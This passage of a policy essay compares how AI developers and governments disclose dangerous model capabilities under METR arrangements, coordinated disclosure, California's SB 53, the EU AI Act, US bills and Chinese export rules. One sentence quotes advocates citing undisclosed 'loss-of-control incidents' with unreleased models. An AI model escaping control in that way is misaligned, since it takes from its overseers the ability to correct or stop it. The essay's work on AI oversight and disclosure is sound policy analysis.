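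The point about authority is the more serious of the two. METR could hire more people and move offices, but a company could still end its voluntary access after a bad report. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that this risk hasn't made it timid, though it has admitted making allowances to keep companies cooperating. A law granting testers a right of access would help.

A second tester could examine the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion, which would at least show whether qualified people agreed. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, though not necessarily on the same questions. But every additional tester could also leak the evidence. A company could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a year or so, when they would be less useful to competitors. Outsiders could then check whether METR had interpreted them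 sensibly.

### What governments could tell each other

Governments also test unreleased models and have to decide what to tell allies. In early 2025 the UK and US each had an AI Safety Institute (both have since changed their names) and belonged to an international network of similar bodies. Most frontier developers were in the US or the UK, so these two institutes had access that other members lacked. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) divides the two institutes' information into three groups.

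| Group | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network by default |
| Grey area | Results of pre-release tests once the model is out, later test results, detailed test methods, forecasts | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Keep from the network by default, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

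Sharing standards and software lets smaller institutes start testing sooner without duplicating work. Agreement on what counts as safe also makes developers less likely to move to the country with the weakest rules. However, shared test results may leak to a competitor or a hostile state. Companies might then stop cooperating with the institute that shared the results, unless the law required them to continue.

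A test result moves from the "high trust" group to the grey area on the day the developer releases the model. This makes sense if competitors are the main worry, because they can then test the model themselves. The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the network. If each of ten institutes independently had a 2% chance of leaking a result, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% if only one ally were told.

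The drawback is that most countries would learn about a dangerous model no sooner than everyone else. A model that can find flaws in a widely used operating system threatens computers everywhere, including in countries with no AI industry. Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share some sensitive material in less detail. For example, an institute might tell its partners to prepare for better automated hacking within six months, without giving a score or naming the developer.

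### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities would create a regular system for warnings like this. A dual-use capability, such as finding software flaws, can do serious harm as well as good. The idea of coordinated disclosure comes from responsible disclosure in computer security.

The proposed system has three roles. A finder discovers the capability and reports it. This could be a developer, an outside tester or a government scientist. A coordinator, preferably inside the government, decides how serious the report is and who needs to see it. Defenders then prepare. They might be a cybersecurity agency, power grid operators or, for a biological danger, companies that make DNA to order.

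Suppose a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the cybersecurity agency. The agency checks the finding and works with the developer, perhaps using the model itself, to find and repair the weaknesses before attackers learn that such a model exists. They lose this head start if the news leaks to someone who already has a comparable model.

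Project Glasswing did some of this with Mythos, but Anthropic chose the partners and announced the model publicly on the same day. A government coordinator could include organisations the developer had overlooked and warn them without telling the whole industry. The coordinator would have to sort the reports carefully, since the maintainers who received thousands of Anthropic's findings could not keep up.

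Warning other AI companies is awkward because they are defenders as well as rivals. A developer with a similar model may need a warning so that it can check for the same danger and tighten its security, but the warning could also lead it to speed up its own development. Leaving out the finder's name and scores would help, though with so few frontier developers, a rival might guess the name. The coordinator could reduce the risk by alerting other developers only when they have something specific to check or repair, and by telling them only what they need to do it.

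The system also needs a precise definition of what to report. If the definition is vague, cautious companies may report every unusual result to avoid blame, while others may decide their findings don't qualify. The coordinator could then have too many reports to read and still miss an important result.

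## Disclosure laws and their exceptions for secrets

Coordinated disclosure works only if developers report what they find, and so far they have mostly done so by choice. California and the European Union now require some of this reporting. California's law makes more information public, while the EU's rules give the regulator a fuller account. Both let companies keep valuable secrets out of their public documents, and whether anyone else sees those secrets depends on the details of the exceptions.

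### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law deals with catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack on its own.

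A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and protects unreleased weights. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them.

The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send the full text to the state, so a redacted passage may never leave the company unless an investigator demands it.

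Some information goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Only staff who need the summary may see it, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The office may pass safety incident reports and whistleblower complaints to the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. An early warning about an unreleased model might therefore go no further than the state office.

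The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. If spies copied a model and only studied it, the company would not have to report the theft.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. The law relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their reasons, and lets the government check. They think California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have followed California's example.

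### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies.

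A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the code, it also gives the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and, by the time it releases the model, a full report on the risks. It can have up to 15 more working days for the full report if it submits an interim one. The report contains the test results, explains how the developer ran the tests, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only if a national security law requires it to.

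The public gets much less information. The Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data used for training, which can be general enough to protect trade secrets. The code also calls for them to publish shortened versions of the framework and the risk report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

In return for the fuller reports, the Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need to assess the risk, and they must protect it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement.

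The code also requires signatories to protect unreleased weights from at least outside thieves and insiders. They must track every device that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, and restrict which people and programs can access them. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption for weaker models is sensible because a thief would gain little from their weights. Their training methods might still be new to a rival, so exempting those would be less sensible, but the code's detailed rules are about weights.

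### One dangerous score under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and finds that it can complete 70% of a set of simulated attacks on company networks, up from 40% for its previous model. Staff start using the model in April, and the company puts it on sale in September.

In California, the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside it about the score in March. After April, its next quarterly summary should cover any assessment of the risk from using the model internally, but need not include the score. In September, the company has to publish a summary of its results. It could print the 70%, or redact it as a trade secret and explain why. It could also leave the number out and write that the model stayed below the company's own danger threshold. The company wouldn't have to justify that omission, because it isn't a redaction.

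Vague disclosures are probably a bigger loophole than the exceptions for secrets. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement can be true. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that SB 53 and the EU's rules both call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. Two companies could therefore use different tests and thresholds, which would make their results hard to compare.

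In the EU, the Commission might hear about the model before March, because the developer may know in advance that the training run will cross the threshold. That notice concerns computing power, so it wouldn't contain the score. The AI Office could request technical documents, but the preamble says the Act's duties for these models should not apply to purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The office might therefore not see the score until September, when it would also receive the details needed to interpret it. The public might read only a general description.

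The score is most sensitive between March and September, before rivals can test the model themselves. California's quarterly summary might reveal the danger during those months, while the EU's fuller report could arrive after September. Once the model is on sale, the argument for treating its score as a trade secret is much weaker.

### When a private release has to become public

SB 53 also limits a developer's ability to share a dangerous model with defenders in secret. It counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos to search their own software for flaws, which seems to count as use. If so, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the day the partners got access. It could have redacted sensitive passages, but the report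 would still have revealed that the model existed. The law required only the risk assessments, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic published an olympiad score.

As originally written, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a developer postpone its public report if it was sharing a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. The developer would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time it shared the model, and publish it when the model became available without those obligations. Defenders could then start work before rivals heard about the model, and at least one outside body would know about the danger.

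### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026. Mollenkamp reported that, days before members of Congress unveiled a draft bill in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

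The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published rules on secrets. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the first version, which the House referred to its committees on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text closes two of the gaps in California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Act and code | FRONTIER Act, July text |
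|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted passages | Stay with the company | Reach the AI Office, with rare exceptions | Go to the Commerce Department |
| Risks from models that only staff use | Quarterly summary to the state | Possibly nothing until release | Quarterly summary to the Commerce Department |
| Stolen weights | Report within 15 days if somebody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Report within 72 hours |

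FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft also dropped the requirement for actual harm. Dropping it makes sense for model theft, because the thief may not use the model for months and the government may want to warn other developers.

Under the July text, outside auditors could see unredacted material, but a developer could make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess them at least every six months. That organisation would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it before the government saw it. The organisation would also have to describe any material limits on its access. METR's arrangements with developers, by contrast, rest on agreements that either side can end.

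The July text is weaker at limiting how many officials could read the reports. It restricts them to federal staff with a specific need to know, but also lets every state attorney general opt in to receive them, including the quarterly summaries about unreleased models. If 30 states opted in, 31 governments would have the reports, and a spy would need to break into only one of them.

Two newer proposals would give the government more power. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider this act the strongest of the bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require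 developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised more transparency, government oversight and due process but didn't explain how evaluators would protect what they learned. Existing law would help, since a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year. It would help less once evaluators change jobs, as experts in this field often do. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential reports, and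 another has joined Anthropic.

If models required government approval, rivals would learn from an announced refusal that the developer had something unusually powerful. A long delay could also suggest this. Unlike the developers in Haotian Ding's model, a company waiting for a licence couldn't choose to stay silent. The regulator could reduce the risk by keeping applications confidential and announcing only approvals, but the public would then not hear about blocked models.

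All three proposals will have to start again in the new Congress in January unless they pass before then.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls that would restrict what companies may send abroad but don't cover what they tell the public about danger. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

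The exemption is realistic because no government can recall a method that thousands of people have downloaded. Foreign companies could keep using the method DeepSeek published for R1, while an unpublished improvement to it might need a licence. A Chinese company that wanted to work freely with foreign partners might therefore have a reason to publish early, unless publishing a new method itself required a licence. American export rules also exempt most published information.

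The draft leaves a large gap because it covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign competitor could still use that access to distil a Chinese model.

Until the final list takes effect, companies also have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The ministry will therefore learn which companies have technology that foreigners want, but not necessarily whether that technology is dangerous.

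### Too much secrecy or too many reports

Many critics think companies still hide too much. ARI, which advocates for AI regulation, and a coalition of other organisations told Senate leaders in September that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI, 2026). They said lawmakers and the public had no meaningful insight into what those models could do, and they wanted mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

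Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025 that companies should disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them. It noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results. SB 53 now forbids that delay, but it still lets a company wait until release to tell the public. One reader replied that everybody wants accountability without leaks to rivals or hostile states, and that the hard part is designing a way to get it. Since immediate publication would also alert rivals, a confidential report to the government looks like the better rule before release.

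Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups answered that going without outside auditors would be riskier.

Hedger's concern is reasonable because governments sometimes fail to protect secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. An office that collects reports from every frontier developer would be an obvious target, as METR is.

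But the damage from a theft would depend on what the reports contained. California's quarterly summaries describe risks and need not include weights or training methods, so a thief might learn that a company was ahead without learning how to catch up. The EU's reports would reveal more, including how a developer tests its models and where its safeguards are weak. An evaluator working inside a company could examine the most sensitive evidence there and send the government only a conclusion, which would leave less to steal from government computers.

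The laws could also be more specific about security. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services only to take "all necessary precautions" with the reports it receives. Knowing what those precautions are would help developers decide how much detail to include in their next summaries.
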